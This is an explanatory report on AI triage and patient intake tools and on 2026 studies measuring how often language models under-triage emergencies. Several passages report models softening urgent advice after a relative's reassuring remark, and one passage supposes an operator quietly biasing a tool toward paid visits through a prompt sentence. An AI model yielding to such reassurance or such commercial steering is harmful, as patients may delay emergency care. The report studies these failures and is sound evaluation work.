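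The 99.10% is also for a single answer. If a patient answers five questions and the errors are independent, the chance of no errors is about 96%. Multiplying that by the 84.66% for choosing the chart gives about an 81% chance that the patient starts on the right chart and follows it correctly. Some errors wouldn't change the final advice, but real patients are probably harder to understand than simulated ones.

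Many of the misreadings involved questions with several parts. One chart includes a question about whether the patient has recently had chest surgery or a chest injury, or has been coughing severely. A simulated patient replied, "Yeah, a bad cough for days now", and the decision agent recorded "no" because the answer covered only one of the alternatives. Such mistakes accounted for 58.6% of the errors on detailed answers. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that newer ones have long surpassed, so a current version would probably make fewer of them. But a better model would not fix a chart that lacks the right question, and TriageMD cannot detect that it is on the wrong chart.

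Its main advantage is that clinicians can read and edit the charts before anyone uses them, and can later trace the path that led to a piece of advice. With AMIE, they would have to read long passages of generated reasoning instead. Brodeur and colleagues did not show those passages to the patients' doctors, largely because the doctors would not have had time to read them.

### Letting a statistical model set the urgency

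A tool can also have the LLM talk to the patient while a statistical model estimates the urgency. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) built such a tool from the records of emergency patients. It predicts a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level emergency department scale on which 1 is the most urgent.

The tool predicts the level in two stages. The first estimates it from the patient's age and sex, any history of high blood pressure or diabetes, and nine indicators for the main complaint. The second adjusts that estimate using a decision tree of yes-or-no symptoms, and the tool rounds the result to the nearest level. Suppose the first stage gives the man with indigestion a 3.0. If he is sweating, the tree might subtract 0.4, leaving 2.6, which rounds to level 3. If he also has arm pain, it might subtract 0.7 instead, leaving 2.3, which rounds to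 level 2.

Most of the follow-up questions also come from the symptoms in the tree. The LLM puts these questions into plain language, adds a few of its own, and writes the diagnosis, the advice and the handoff summary, but it can't change the urgency level.

Heerschap and colleagues compared this tool with an LLM prompted to do the whole job. For the main comparison, they skipped the interview, gave both tools information from 10,030 hospital records, and checked the results against the levels triage nurses had assigned. They also ran 40 written cases through each tool 20 times to test consistency.

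| | LLM alone | Statistical model plus LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Repeat runs that gave the case's most common level | 85% | 100% |

The statistical model was perfectly consistent but more often wrong, and some of its errors were large. Of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1, it placed 45.1% at level 3 or lower. The LLM alone placed 67.1% of those patients below level 1, but only 1.9% at level 3 or lower.

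The statistical model did worse even though the researchers had fitted it to the same 10,030 records, which should have inflated its score. It also treated any symptom that the record didn't mention as absent, which put it at a disadvantage. Heerschap and colleagues suggest that the fixed questions and yes-or-no symptoms left out information that the LLM could use. They also caution that the tools used different LLMs for some steps, so no single component explains the gap. Both tools lacked the vital signs that the nurses had seen. Because the hospital had admitted every patient in the set, the test provides almost no evidence about whether either tool can recognize people who could safely stay at home.

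These results are evidence against replacing an LLM's judgement with a simple model, but not against using any rules. A tool could use fixed rules that only raise the LLM's urgency level, as Babylon's red-flag rules overrode its calculation. Such rules couldn't cause under-triage by themselves, though they would send more people to hospital unnecessarily. Heerschap and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

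### From the first message to the handoff

A hypothetical tool can illustrate where errors can occur. It questions patients as AMIE does, checks their answers against a fixed list of red flags, and recommends one of the five levels of care in Heerschap and colleagues' study: an ambulance, emergency care, urgent care, a non-urgent primary care visit or self-care.

The man opens the app and writes that he has had indigestion since this morning, that antacids haven't helped, and that he would like an appointment this week. He has reported a symptom, diagnosed it, and chosen his own level of care. The tool should record "discomfort in the upper abdomen, which he calls indigestion". If it records "indigestion" as a fact, every later step will start from his guess. A tool set up mainly to fill appointments might simply offer him one later in the week.

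The follow-up questions then go much as in the earlier table. The last one asks both when the ache started and whether he has been sweating. If he answers only the first part, the tool should treat sweating as unknown and ask again. If it records "no sweating" instead, it won't ask again and will miss the strongest clue after his arm. Heerschap and colleagues' test of the statistical tool had the same problem. Its simulated patients could answer only yes or no, and said "no" to any symptom missing from their records. As a result, 78% of their answers were "no", and nobody can tell how many of those symptoms the real patients had.

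After each answer, the tool compares what it has recorded with its red flags. One rule might be that anyone over 40 with new upper abdominal discomfort and either sweating or arm pain needs emergency assessment. The rule works only if the LLM recognizes that "a bit clammy" means sweating and that an ache the patient blames on gardening still counts as arm pain. AMIE gives its assessment in the fourth of its five phases, which would be too late for this man, who may be having a heart attack, unless the tool could skip the rest of the interview.

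The red flag determines where he is sent, so the tool tells him to call an ambulance. Without such a rule, the LLM would have to judge the urgency, and it could get that wrong even if it suspected a heart attack. Heerschap and colleagues ran four heart attack cases through each tool 20 times. The LLM on its own named a heart attack as the main diagnosis in 58 of 80 runs, and the statistical tool did so in 40. But the statistical tool's usual urgency level matched the nurse's in three of the four cases, while the LLM's matched in two. Four cases are far too few to show which tool is better at triaging heart attacks.

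The wording of the advice can also lead the man to delay care. AMIE presents its assessments tentatively, as possibilities to raise with a doctor, which suits someone who will see that doctor within days. If this tool told him that his symptoms "could have several causes, including heart problems", he might take another antacid and wait.

Choosing a clinician is easy in his case, because the ambulance crew and the emergency department will take over. A cardiologist is the right specialist, but an appointment next week would be too late. The choice would be harder if he had felt the same discomfort for two months, only when climbing stairs, and it always passed after a few minutes' rest. That pattern suggests angina, pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart, and he would need a prompt heart assessment, but a tool that matched "indigestion" to a specialty would book him with a gastroenterologist.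 None of the three designs described here has been shown to be able to make this choice. AMIE's patients were already booked to see primary care clinicians, and the other two studies tested chart-following and urgency rather than the choice of a specialty.

Finally, the tool writes the handoff summary. Heerschap and colleagues had their tools use SBAR, a standard format that stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The man's summary might read:

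| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Man, 58, with upper abdominal discomfort since this morning, which he calls indigestion. Left arm aches. Feels clammy. |
| Background | Unlike his previous indigestion. No relief from antacids. Was digging yesterday, but the ache began today. Heart history and regular medicines not asked. |
| Assessment | Possible heart attack. Acid reflux and muscle strain are less urgent alternatives. |
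| Recommendation | Advised to call an ambulance immediately. |

A well-organized summary can still mislead. The tool cut the interview short, so it never asked about his medicines. If the summary said "no regular medicines" instead of "not asked", a clinician might give him a drug that interacts with one he already takes. "Denies chest pain" would misstate his answer, which was that he felt the discomfort lower down. AMIE sends the doctor the full transcript as well as the summary, so a doctor who has time to look can find such errors.

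The summary also has to reach the right person. Intake tools usually send it to the clinician the patient is due to see, but this man will no longer be going to his appointment. Unless the hospital has connected the tool to the emergency services, the ambulance crew will have to take his history again, and he may well first describe the problem as indigestion.

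## How do the intake services now in use differ from symptom checkers?

The man with indigestion would get a different service depending on where he typed his first message. His hospital's patient portal might have a tool that can read his medical record and book him an appointment with the hospital's doctors. Amazon or Doctronic would offer him a visit with one of its own clinicians. ChatGPT would discuss his symptoms and leave him to arrange any care himself. All of these services use an LLM to converse with patients, so they differ mainly in what the operator has connected it to and who checks its advice.

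### Tools inside a health system

Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut hospital system that owns a stake in K Health, began offering K Health's PatientGPT to tens of thousands of patients in April 2026. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) describes the tool's two modes. In the first, it answers general medical questions from a large knowledge base and sometimes adds details from the patient's record. For example, if someone taking the weight-loss drug Mounjaro asks about gut pain, the answer mentions their prescription. When patients ask about their own symptoms, as they did about a third of the time in early testing, the tool switches to an intake mode. The LLM still holds the conversation, but some of its questions come from fixed clinical flowcharts, and its tone becomes brusque.

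The switch between modes is itself a triage decision. A man who asks "Why have my antacids stopped working?" is asking a general question about a drug, but he may be having a heart attack. If the tool stays in question-and-answer mode, he never reaches the flowcharts. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who runs Hartford's medical group, says that its tool can ask follow-up questions after a routine medication query to find symptoms the patient didn't realize were critical, according to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026).

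At the end of an intake, PatientGPT directs the patient to an emergency room, urgent care, Hartford's 24-hour telehealth service or their own primary care doctor. If it recommends emergency or urgent care, it stops answering questions. The patient therefore can't argue for a milder recommendation, but also can't correct a misunderstanding.

Other K Health customers use similar tools. Atlantic Health launched its version as a beta in MyChart, the patient portal made by the records company Epic, and the beta would reach patients over several months. Patients can book a virtual visit with an Atlantic doctor within the hour. According to *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026), Novant Health's version compares patients' answers with their past lab results and medication lists before it writes the doctor's summary.

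Tampa General's planned service seems narrower. Shryock reports that patients will book a virtual visit between 9 am and 7 pm, and those who need a specialist, laboratory work or an in-person visit will go to the hospital's wider network. If every patient sees a physician, the software can't send anyone home by itself, though a poor AI interview can still mislead the physician.

Kaiser Permanente built its own tool for its 4.9 million patients in Southern California. Patients describe what they need in their own words, and the software suggests an option such as a video visit, a phone visit or a message to a clinician. If a patient mentions chest pain, the software connects them to a nurse, who decides whether they need an emergency department, according to *Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026). This restores a person who can ask what the patient means,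 which hospitals lost when they automated nurses' protocols. It only helps patients whose messages trigger the alert, and a message about "indigestion" might not trigger it.

### Tools tied to a company's own clinicians

Amazon launched Health AI in January 2026 for members of One Medical, the primary care company it bought in 2023. In March it began opening the tool to other US customers. With the user's consent, One Medical retrieves their records through a health information exchange, a network that providers use to share patient data. The tool can also factor in health products the customer has bought on Amazon, such as a blood pressure monitor. In Amazon's example, a patient with asthma develops a cough in flu season. The tool takes into account the patient's medicines and past flare-ups, then asks questions meant to distinguish a routine illness from something more serious. If the patient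 needs a clinician, it offers care from One Medical by message, by video or in person.

When it launched the tool, Amazon said that conversations would not automatically go into the patient's medical record. That protects privacy, but a doctor who later sees the man with indigestion may not know that he asked the tool about it or what the tool advised. Amazon also sells hospitals a separate product, Connect Health, whose AI agents answer the phone and book appointments. Those agents give no clinical advice and transfer urgent calls to staff, according to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026).

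Doctronic patients start with a free, anonymous chat and can't go straight to a doctor. At the end, the tool lists possible diagnoses with probabilities and likely treatment plans. It also writes a clinical note, which the patient can take to any doctor or use for a video visit with a Doctronic doctor. Doctronic says the tool uses more than 100 specialized AI agents, with one taking the history and others debating the diagnosis until they agree. In Utah, its software also renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines without a physician approving each renewal, under a state program that can waive some licensing rules.

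### General chatbots and booking links

OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect data from Apple Health, supported hospitals and One Medical, according to the company's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. The page says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment and that people with urgent symptoms should seek help immediately.

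Nearly a third of adults in a March 2026 poll cited by HealthTech said they had typed symptoms into a generative AI tool. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Hartford, by comparison, aims to have invited just over a million adults to try PatientGPT by the end of 2026, so ChatGPT's mistakes could affect far more people. In an early test summarized in epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), ChatGPT rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

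A chatbot whose operator employs no doctors can book appointments with doctors through an outside service. Zocdoc, an online scheduling company, has connected its system to Google's Gemini and, in December, to Meta's assistant, Muse. Muse users describe what they need, compare doctors and have Muse book a confirmed appointment (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse*). Zocdoc lists more than 200,000 providers, and most of its appointments take place within 24 to 72 hours. AI agents have to register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before they book (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*).

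Zocdoc says bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September. At that rate, bookings would grow more than a hundredfold in three months, but the company gave no starting number, so the total may still be small.

Fast booking makes it more important to choose the right kind of care. The man could ask for a gastroenterologist and get a confirmed appointment for tomorrow with one who takes his insurance. Checking availability and insurance doesn't show whether he needs an ambulance, so the chatbot has to raise that possibility before it looks for a slot.

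### Who checks the advice

During Hartford's pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation. K Health co-founder Ran Shaul told Palmer that after the launch, clinicians would read a random sample of about 20 conversations a day and a second AI agent would review every conversation. Hartford also planned to report to its AI governance board after every 500 to 1,000 conversations.

Twenty conversations a day is a small sample for clinicians to catch rare errors in. If one conversation in 500 contained dangerous advice, they would see an example about every 25 days. If patients had 2,000 conversations a day, about 100 would contain dangerous advice in that time. Safety therefore depends heavily on how many of these errors the AI reviewer catches, which neither Palmer nor HealthTech reports.

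The pilot's 400 conversations showed no apparent safety problems. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.75%. If only a third of those patients described their own symptoms, as in the earlier testing, the upper limit for symptom conversations is about 2%. In a separate test, people deliberately tried to make the tool fail. It failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, and its errors included under-triage. Hartford did not specify the scenarios, so the figure is hard to interpret. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher in Boston, told Palmer that a very low failure rate would only have meant that the testers weren't trying hard enough.

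Amazon uses "auditor" agents that review conversations as they happen and "sentinel" agents that monitor the whole system, and either can lead to review by a human clinician. Kayser reports that Will Kimbrough, a senior physician at Amazon, also described continuing human review, but doesn't give the share of conversations that people read. At Doctronic, physicians design and update the guidelines behind the AI. The company advises users in its FAQ to go over the AI's recommendations with a medical professional, so a patient who never books a visit has to arrange that check themselves. OpenAI's help page describes no clinician review of individual answers.

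An appointment gives doctors a good chance to check the AI's summary, but it is a poor way to catch under-triage because patients wrongly told to stay at home don't have one. Laurah Turner, a medical AI specialist at the University of Cincinnati, asked how Hartford would find out about an under-triaged patient whom the AI reviewer had missed. Hartford could search its records for people who arrived in its emergency departments within days of being advised to wait. The search would miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home, but a symptom checker with no access to records couldn't run it at all.

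### What has changed since symptom checkers

The table compares typical products, and individual ones differ.

| | Symptom checkers | Health-system tools | Tools with company clinicians | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Mostly fixed choices | Free text | Free text | Free text or speech |
| Choice of questions | A question tree or a probability engine | An LLM, with fixed flowcharts in PatientGPT's intake mode | LLM agents | An LLM, with no set interview |
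| Access to records | Usually none | The hospital's own records | Records from exchange networks, with consent | Whatever the user connects |
| Output | Possible conditions, an urgency level, or both | Answers, a level of care and often a summary for the doctor | Answers and next steps; Doctronic adds diagnoses and a clinical note | Answers and explanations |
| Booking | Usually none | The hospital's own services | Mainly the company's clinicians | Through outside services such as Zocdoc, in some chatbots |
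| Human review | Usually none of individual sessions | A sample of conversations at Hartford | Some review at Amazon; a doctor at Doctronic if the patient books | None described for ChatGPT |
| Repeatability and auditability | The same answers give the same advice, and rules are easy to trace | Staff can trace the flowcharts, but the LLM's wording and interpretation can vary | Advice can vary, and its reasons are hard to trace | Advice can vary, and its reasons are hard to trace |

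The differences in the first two rows and the last row come mainly from the language model, which also makes the tool harder to test. For ordinary software, developers can write a script that covers every combination of events, Trevor Berceau of Epic told Palmer. Epic couldn't do that for Emmie, its chatbot for patients, so it built a suite of automated tests and had developers try to make the chatbot misbehave. PatientGPT's flowcharts restore some of the predictability of ordinary software, but only if the language model interprets the patient's answers correctly.

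A symptom checker could also read patient records and book appointments if it were integrated with the systems that handle them. To use a record, it would need a connection to it and a rule for applying what it contains, but not a language model. Suppose Babylon's probability engine had found heart disease in the man's record, and this had tripled his starting probability of a heart attack from 5% to 15%. With the invented harm scores used earlier, the engine advised emergency care above about 10.5%, so it would have sent him to hospital before asking about sweat or his arm.

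Some older symptom checkers already connected patients with clinicians. Babylon's app combined its checker with video appointments with the company's own GPs, and NHS 111 online can arrange for a nurse to call the patient back. Today's intake tools differ in how freely the patient can talk during the automated interview and in how much information the doctor receives from it.

Older tools have also added language models. Kaiser's began as the Virtual Safety Net, which scanned what patients wrote when they booked their own appointments and looked for urgent risks. It worked but was difficult to expand, Lubell reports, so Kaiser built the current system, which includes LLMs and makes the safety check part of booking. A study of that system found an adjusted successful-booking rate of about 54%, but that rate doesn't measure whether people booked the right kind of care. The names also overlap,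 since Doctronic sells its LLM-based interview as an "AI symptom checker".

Integration may make a chatbot safer. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that a hospital's chatbot is "structurally safer" than one that can't directly get the patient an appointment. The benefit of using records is less certain. Rodman expects models will eventually use them to make better decisions but says "we're not there yet". Records are also incomplete, because not every provider shares data. If the man's record doesn't mention heart disease, he may not have it, or the clinic that diagnosed it may not have sent its files.

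### Whether the operator's income affects the advice

Most of these operators gain when the tool recommends their own services. Palmer writes that hospital chatbots "can funnel patients toward care in their own system", and Hartford planned a version that would let new patients join its primary care practices. Amazon offers members of Prime, its subscription program, up to five free message consultations with One Medical, then charges $29 for each. The offer covers people aged 18 to 64 who are not on a government health plan, and it excludes ten states, according to Amazon's *Health AI Introductory Offer*. More than 30 conditions qualify, including acid reflux. An eligible man who thinks he has indigestion could therefore get a free consultation for it, and his safety would depend on the tool or the clinician recognizing that it might be something else.

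The likely direction of any bias depends on what the operator sells. A company that sells only video visits earns nothing when its tool recommends self-care or an emergency department, so it has a reason to steer both groups of patients to video visits. Sending a patient who needs an emergency department to a video visit is the more dangerous error, although a competent video doctor may spot the problem and redirect the patient. A hospital system with its own emergency department has less reason to make that error, but it might favor its own department over a closer one. Kaiser collects premiums as well as providing care, so an extra visit generally adds to its costs, and it may have an incentive to recommend cheaper care.

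Unnecessary visits would be easy to miss in the usual tests. If 600 of 1,000 users need only self-care and a tool sends 60 of them to a $39 video visit, the company takes in $2,340. The tool's "safety" score would not change under the definition used in the Babylon and Swedish studies, which counts overly urgent advice as safe. A buyer would have to check accuracy on self-care cases separately to notice the unnecessary visits.

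A company could also introduce such a bias without patients seeing it. In Babylon's engine, one number set the penalty for recommending more urgent care. In an LLM tool, one sentence in the prompt might be enough, such as an instruction to offer a visit whenever the patient seems unsure. Nothing in the companies' descriptions suggests that any of them has done this deliberately. A tool could become biased by accident if its designers judged versions by how many users booked a visit.

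Patients can sometimes see doctors other than the operator's own. Doctronic lets them take the clinical note elsewhere, and Amazon's tool can also connect them with doctors on Zocdoc, Pennic reports. But Zocdoc tells medical practices that doctors pay a fee when patients find and book them through its link with Gemini, so it earns money from bookings and not from advice to wait. OpenAI has no clinic of its own to send patients to, and it says that it doesn't use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertisements.

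The companies' pages show that the incentive exists but include no test of whether it changes the advice. Neither Amazon's announcement nor Doctronic's FAQ gives the share of users whom the tool sends to the company's clinicians, to other providers or to self-care. Those shares alone would be hard to interpret, because people who open an app that sells doctor's visits may be more likely to need a doctor. A fairer test would be to give the same patient cases to two versions of a tool, one that can book the operator's clinicians and one that can't, and have independent doctors judge any difference in the advice.

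## How accurately do they judge urgency in written test cases?

In studies published in 2026, LLMs missed between about 1% and nearly all of the emergencies described in vignettes. The rate depended on the model, the cases and the required answer format.

### Comparisons with symptom checkers

An early comparison from 2023, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, used clinical data from 37 emergency department patients and checked each tool's advice against the judgement of three physicians:

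| Tool | Agreed with at least two physicians | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 62% | 14% |
| WebMD | 70% | 19% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 59% | 41% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 76% | 22% |

ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians most often, but it gave unsafe advice in eight cases, compared with five for Ada. That difference could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT 3.5 was never too cautious, and it gave unsafe advice in 15 cases, almost twice as many as ChatGPT 4.0. Results for an old model are therefore a poor guide to how its successors will perform.

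Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten vignettes to ChatGPT, Gemini and NHS 111 online, and checked only whether each tool sent the patient to an emergency department. Each tool was right in nine of the ten cases. NHS 111 missed a case of acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and offered a call from a nurse instead. Both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to hospital when a GP could have treated it. NHS 111's error was more dangerous, although the nurse might have caught it. The chatbots' error is debatable, because Brown assumed the patient could see a GP promptly.

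Ten cases are too few to show which tools are more accurate, since a tool that scores nine out of ten could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The scoring also favored tools that hedged, because Brown counted the most urgent option when a tool offered several. Gemini therefore got full credit for a case of ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding) even though it also suggested less urgent care, which a real patient might have chosen.

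The chatbots were quicker, asking one follow-up question in total across 20 conversations. NHS 111 asked between 8 and 22 questions in each of the seven cases that it didn't flag on its opening page. The chatbots could ask so few because the vignettes already contained the important facts, which a real patient's first message might not.

Brown cites a 2025 comparison of symptom checkers, LLMs and laypeople by Kopka and colleagues as evidence that LLMs tend to be more cautious than dedicated symptom checkers. The kidney infection case fits that pattern, but ChatGPT 3.5's record does not. In Schmieding and colleagues' study, the median layperson identified more emergencies than the median symptom checker. An LLM that only matches a symptom checker may therefore add nothing to the patient's own judgement, a possibility that researchers at Oxford have since tested in a randomized experiment.

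### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

The 52% figure for missed emergencies mentioned earlier comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Mount Sinai, and the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, is Mount Sinai's chief AI officer. They tested an early version of OpenAI's health feature from January 9 to 11, 2026, days after its launch.

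The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone close to the patient had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. They instructed the tool in every prompt to answer with a single letter for one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first.

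Three physicians set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half were borderline cases in which the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels. These are the results for the first half:

| Correct level | Scenarios | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
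| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

Tables in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* show that the study's 35% and 48% figures are accuracy rates, so the failure rates were 65% and 52%. News reports have differed over what the figures measure, partly because the abstract gives both in a clause about "the most dangerous failures". Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, interpreted the 35% correctly.

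The 65% makes ChatGPT Health's performance look worse than it was. It sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency department, and most of its errors were only one level too high. Many also reflected missing information. It over-triaged 95% of home-care cases when given only symptoms and history, but 34% when also given test results. For a 24-year-old with a sore throat, it usually recommended seeing a doctor because the cause might be strep, a bacterial infection. When the vignette included a negative strep test, it always recommended staying at home. The physicians had set home care as the correct level for both versions, but many doctors would also want the test first.

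The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concerned just two scenarios. After peer reviewers questioned how few emergencies there were, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis, and a tear in the body's main artery. The numbers of under-triaged responses were:

| Scenario | Symptoms and history only | With test results and other findings |
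|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. His blood tests showed slightly raised carbon dioxide, a sign that his breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health noted this sign in its explanation but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Another test case involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that always needs emergency treatment. The tool recognized the condition, but more information made its advice worse, as some responses treated the patient's near-normal results as a reason to wait.

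These are serious errors, but 52% is not a general rate of missed emergencies. If the researchers had included the four textbook cases in the main test, the rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. If they had included only the asthma case, it would have been 88%. One reviewer wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", since most of the 16 test conditions barely affected its answers. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gives the totals of 60 scenarios and 960 interactions but doesn't mention that the headline result comes from only two scenarios. None of the emergencies was a heart attack, so the study provides no direct evidence about the man with indigestion.

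The rate of missed emergencies also depends on which cases the physicians decided needed emergency care. In 12 borderline scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach, they accepted either emergency care or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Stricter physicians would have counted those answers as missed emergencies too. Under the standard the study used, only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline scenarios were less urgent than was safe.

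### Reassuring remarks and crisis banners

Half of the prompts included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". For borderline cases, such a remark raised the share of responses in which ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its baseline answer from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The paper's odds ratio is 11.7, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6, based on a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario.

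The odds ratio counts changes in both directions, and some of the remarks were false alarms, although the abstract attributes the ratio to family or friends playing down the symptoms. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent than the baseline and 19 were more urgent. Nearly all changes that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Remarks therefore changed this tool's answers mainly when the right answer was already uncertain.

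The patient's race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than among white patients.

The researchers also examined a banner that directs users to a US suicide crisis line. They wrote 14 vignettes about patients with suicidal thoughts and ran each 16 times. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, with no sensible pattern. It appeared less often for patients who had thought of a method (16 of 96 responses) than for patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method (23 of 96). In one scenario, it appeared every time until the researchers added normal blood results, after which it never appeared. With or without those results, the tool always recommended seeing a doctor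 within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify its errors. It averaged 79% when the tool was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the researchers found no clear link between confidence and accuracy after accounting for differences between the vignettes.

### The Macquarie reply

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse reported. Enrico Coiera, who had earlier criticized Babylon's claims, and two colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested a version of that argument in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026). They objected that the Mount Sinai prompts resembled an exam because the prompts forced the tool to pick a letter, told it to rely only on the information in the message, and stopped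 it from asking questions.

The Macquarie team wrote 17 scenarios of its own and gave them to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the models read patient-style messages, they chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time if they had to answer in the exam format and 70.1% of the time if they could answer freely. The improvement was modest and varied by model, from a gain of 14.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a loss of 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the team used the exam format with organized clinical text, which is closer to what Mount Sinai did, accuracy was 68.0%, only about two points below the free answers.

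The effect was much larger in a single asthma case. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in all 25 runs when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. For some models, then, the letter was a poor guide to the advice they would have given a patient.

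The Macquarie team also ran the exact Mount Sinai prompts for asthma without test results on two of their models. Combining those runs with the others separates the effect of the format from that of the model:

| Model | Source of the asthma case | Form of answer | Emergency care recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Mount Sinai | Letter | 1 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | Mount Sinai | Letter | 16 of 16 |
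| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mount Sinai | Letter | 7 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | Macquarie | Letter | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | Macquarie | Free text | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Macquarie | Letter | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Macquarie | Free text | 25 of 25 |

In the first two rows, the case and the format are the same, yet ChatGPT Health nearly always failed and GPT-5.2 never did. So the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's result. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that the product was running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. That may have contributed, as may OpenAI's instructions for the product. But GPT-5.2 did badly on Macquarie's own asthma case in the same letter format, so the wording of the case also matters. When the team cut that case down to the brief message a patient might type, all five models chose emergency care in every run, even in the letter format.

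Removing the exam format from the original prompts did not help. The team gradually removed the instructions from one version of the Mount Sinai asthma case, which included a remark and an obstacle to care. Two of the five models recommended emergency care with the full prompt, but none did in either of two attempts when only the patient's information was left. Results for ketoacidosis were mixed but mostly worse. The title's claim that format, not capability, drives the failure is therefore too strong.

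The exact prompts also revealed a weakness that the Mount Sinai study had not found in ChatGPT Health. A remark from someone close to the patient can evidently lead some models not to recommend emergency care for a clear emergency. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of 16 asthma and ketoacidosis prompts without such a remark, but in only 3 of 16 with one.

The Macquarie study has other limits. The team could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia at the time. Two of the tested LLMs also graded the free-text answers. They agreed on 94.7% of the answers in the main test, but for three replies about the original ketoacidosis case, one chose the most urgent level and the other the least urgent, possibly because the two studies' lettered urgency scales run in opposite directions. The messages sounded more like ones from patients, but researchers wrote them, and the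 models had to respond to a single message.

### Results for newer models

Two studies from late 2026 let newer models answer freely and had specialists grade the replies. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July. Fifty of the questions described patients who needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately. The results for those 50 were:

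| Model | Acceptable level of urgency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 62% | 22% |

The rows don't add up to 100%. The remaining replies can't be over-triage, because these patients already needed the most urgent level, but some may not have recommended a clear level. If every answer without acceptable advice is counted as a failure, the models failed on 16%, 28% and 38% of the emergencies. The physicians who graded the replies did not know which model had written them, so this is good evidence that models still miss emergencies when they can answer in their own words.

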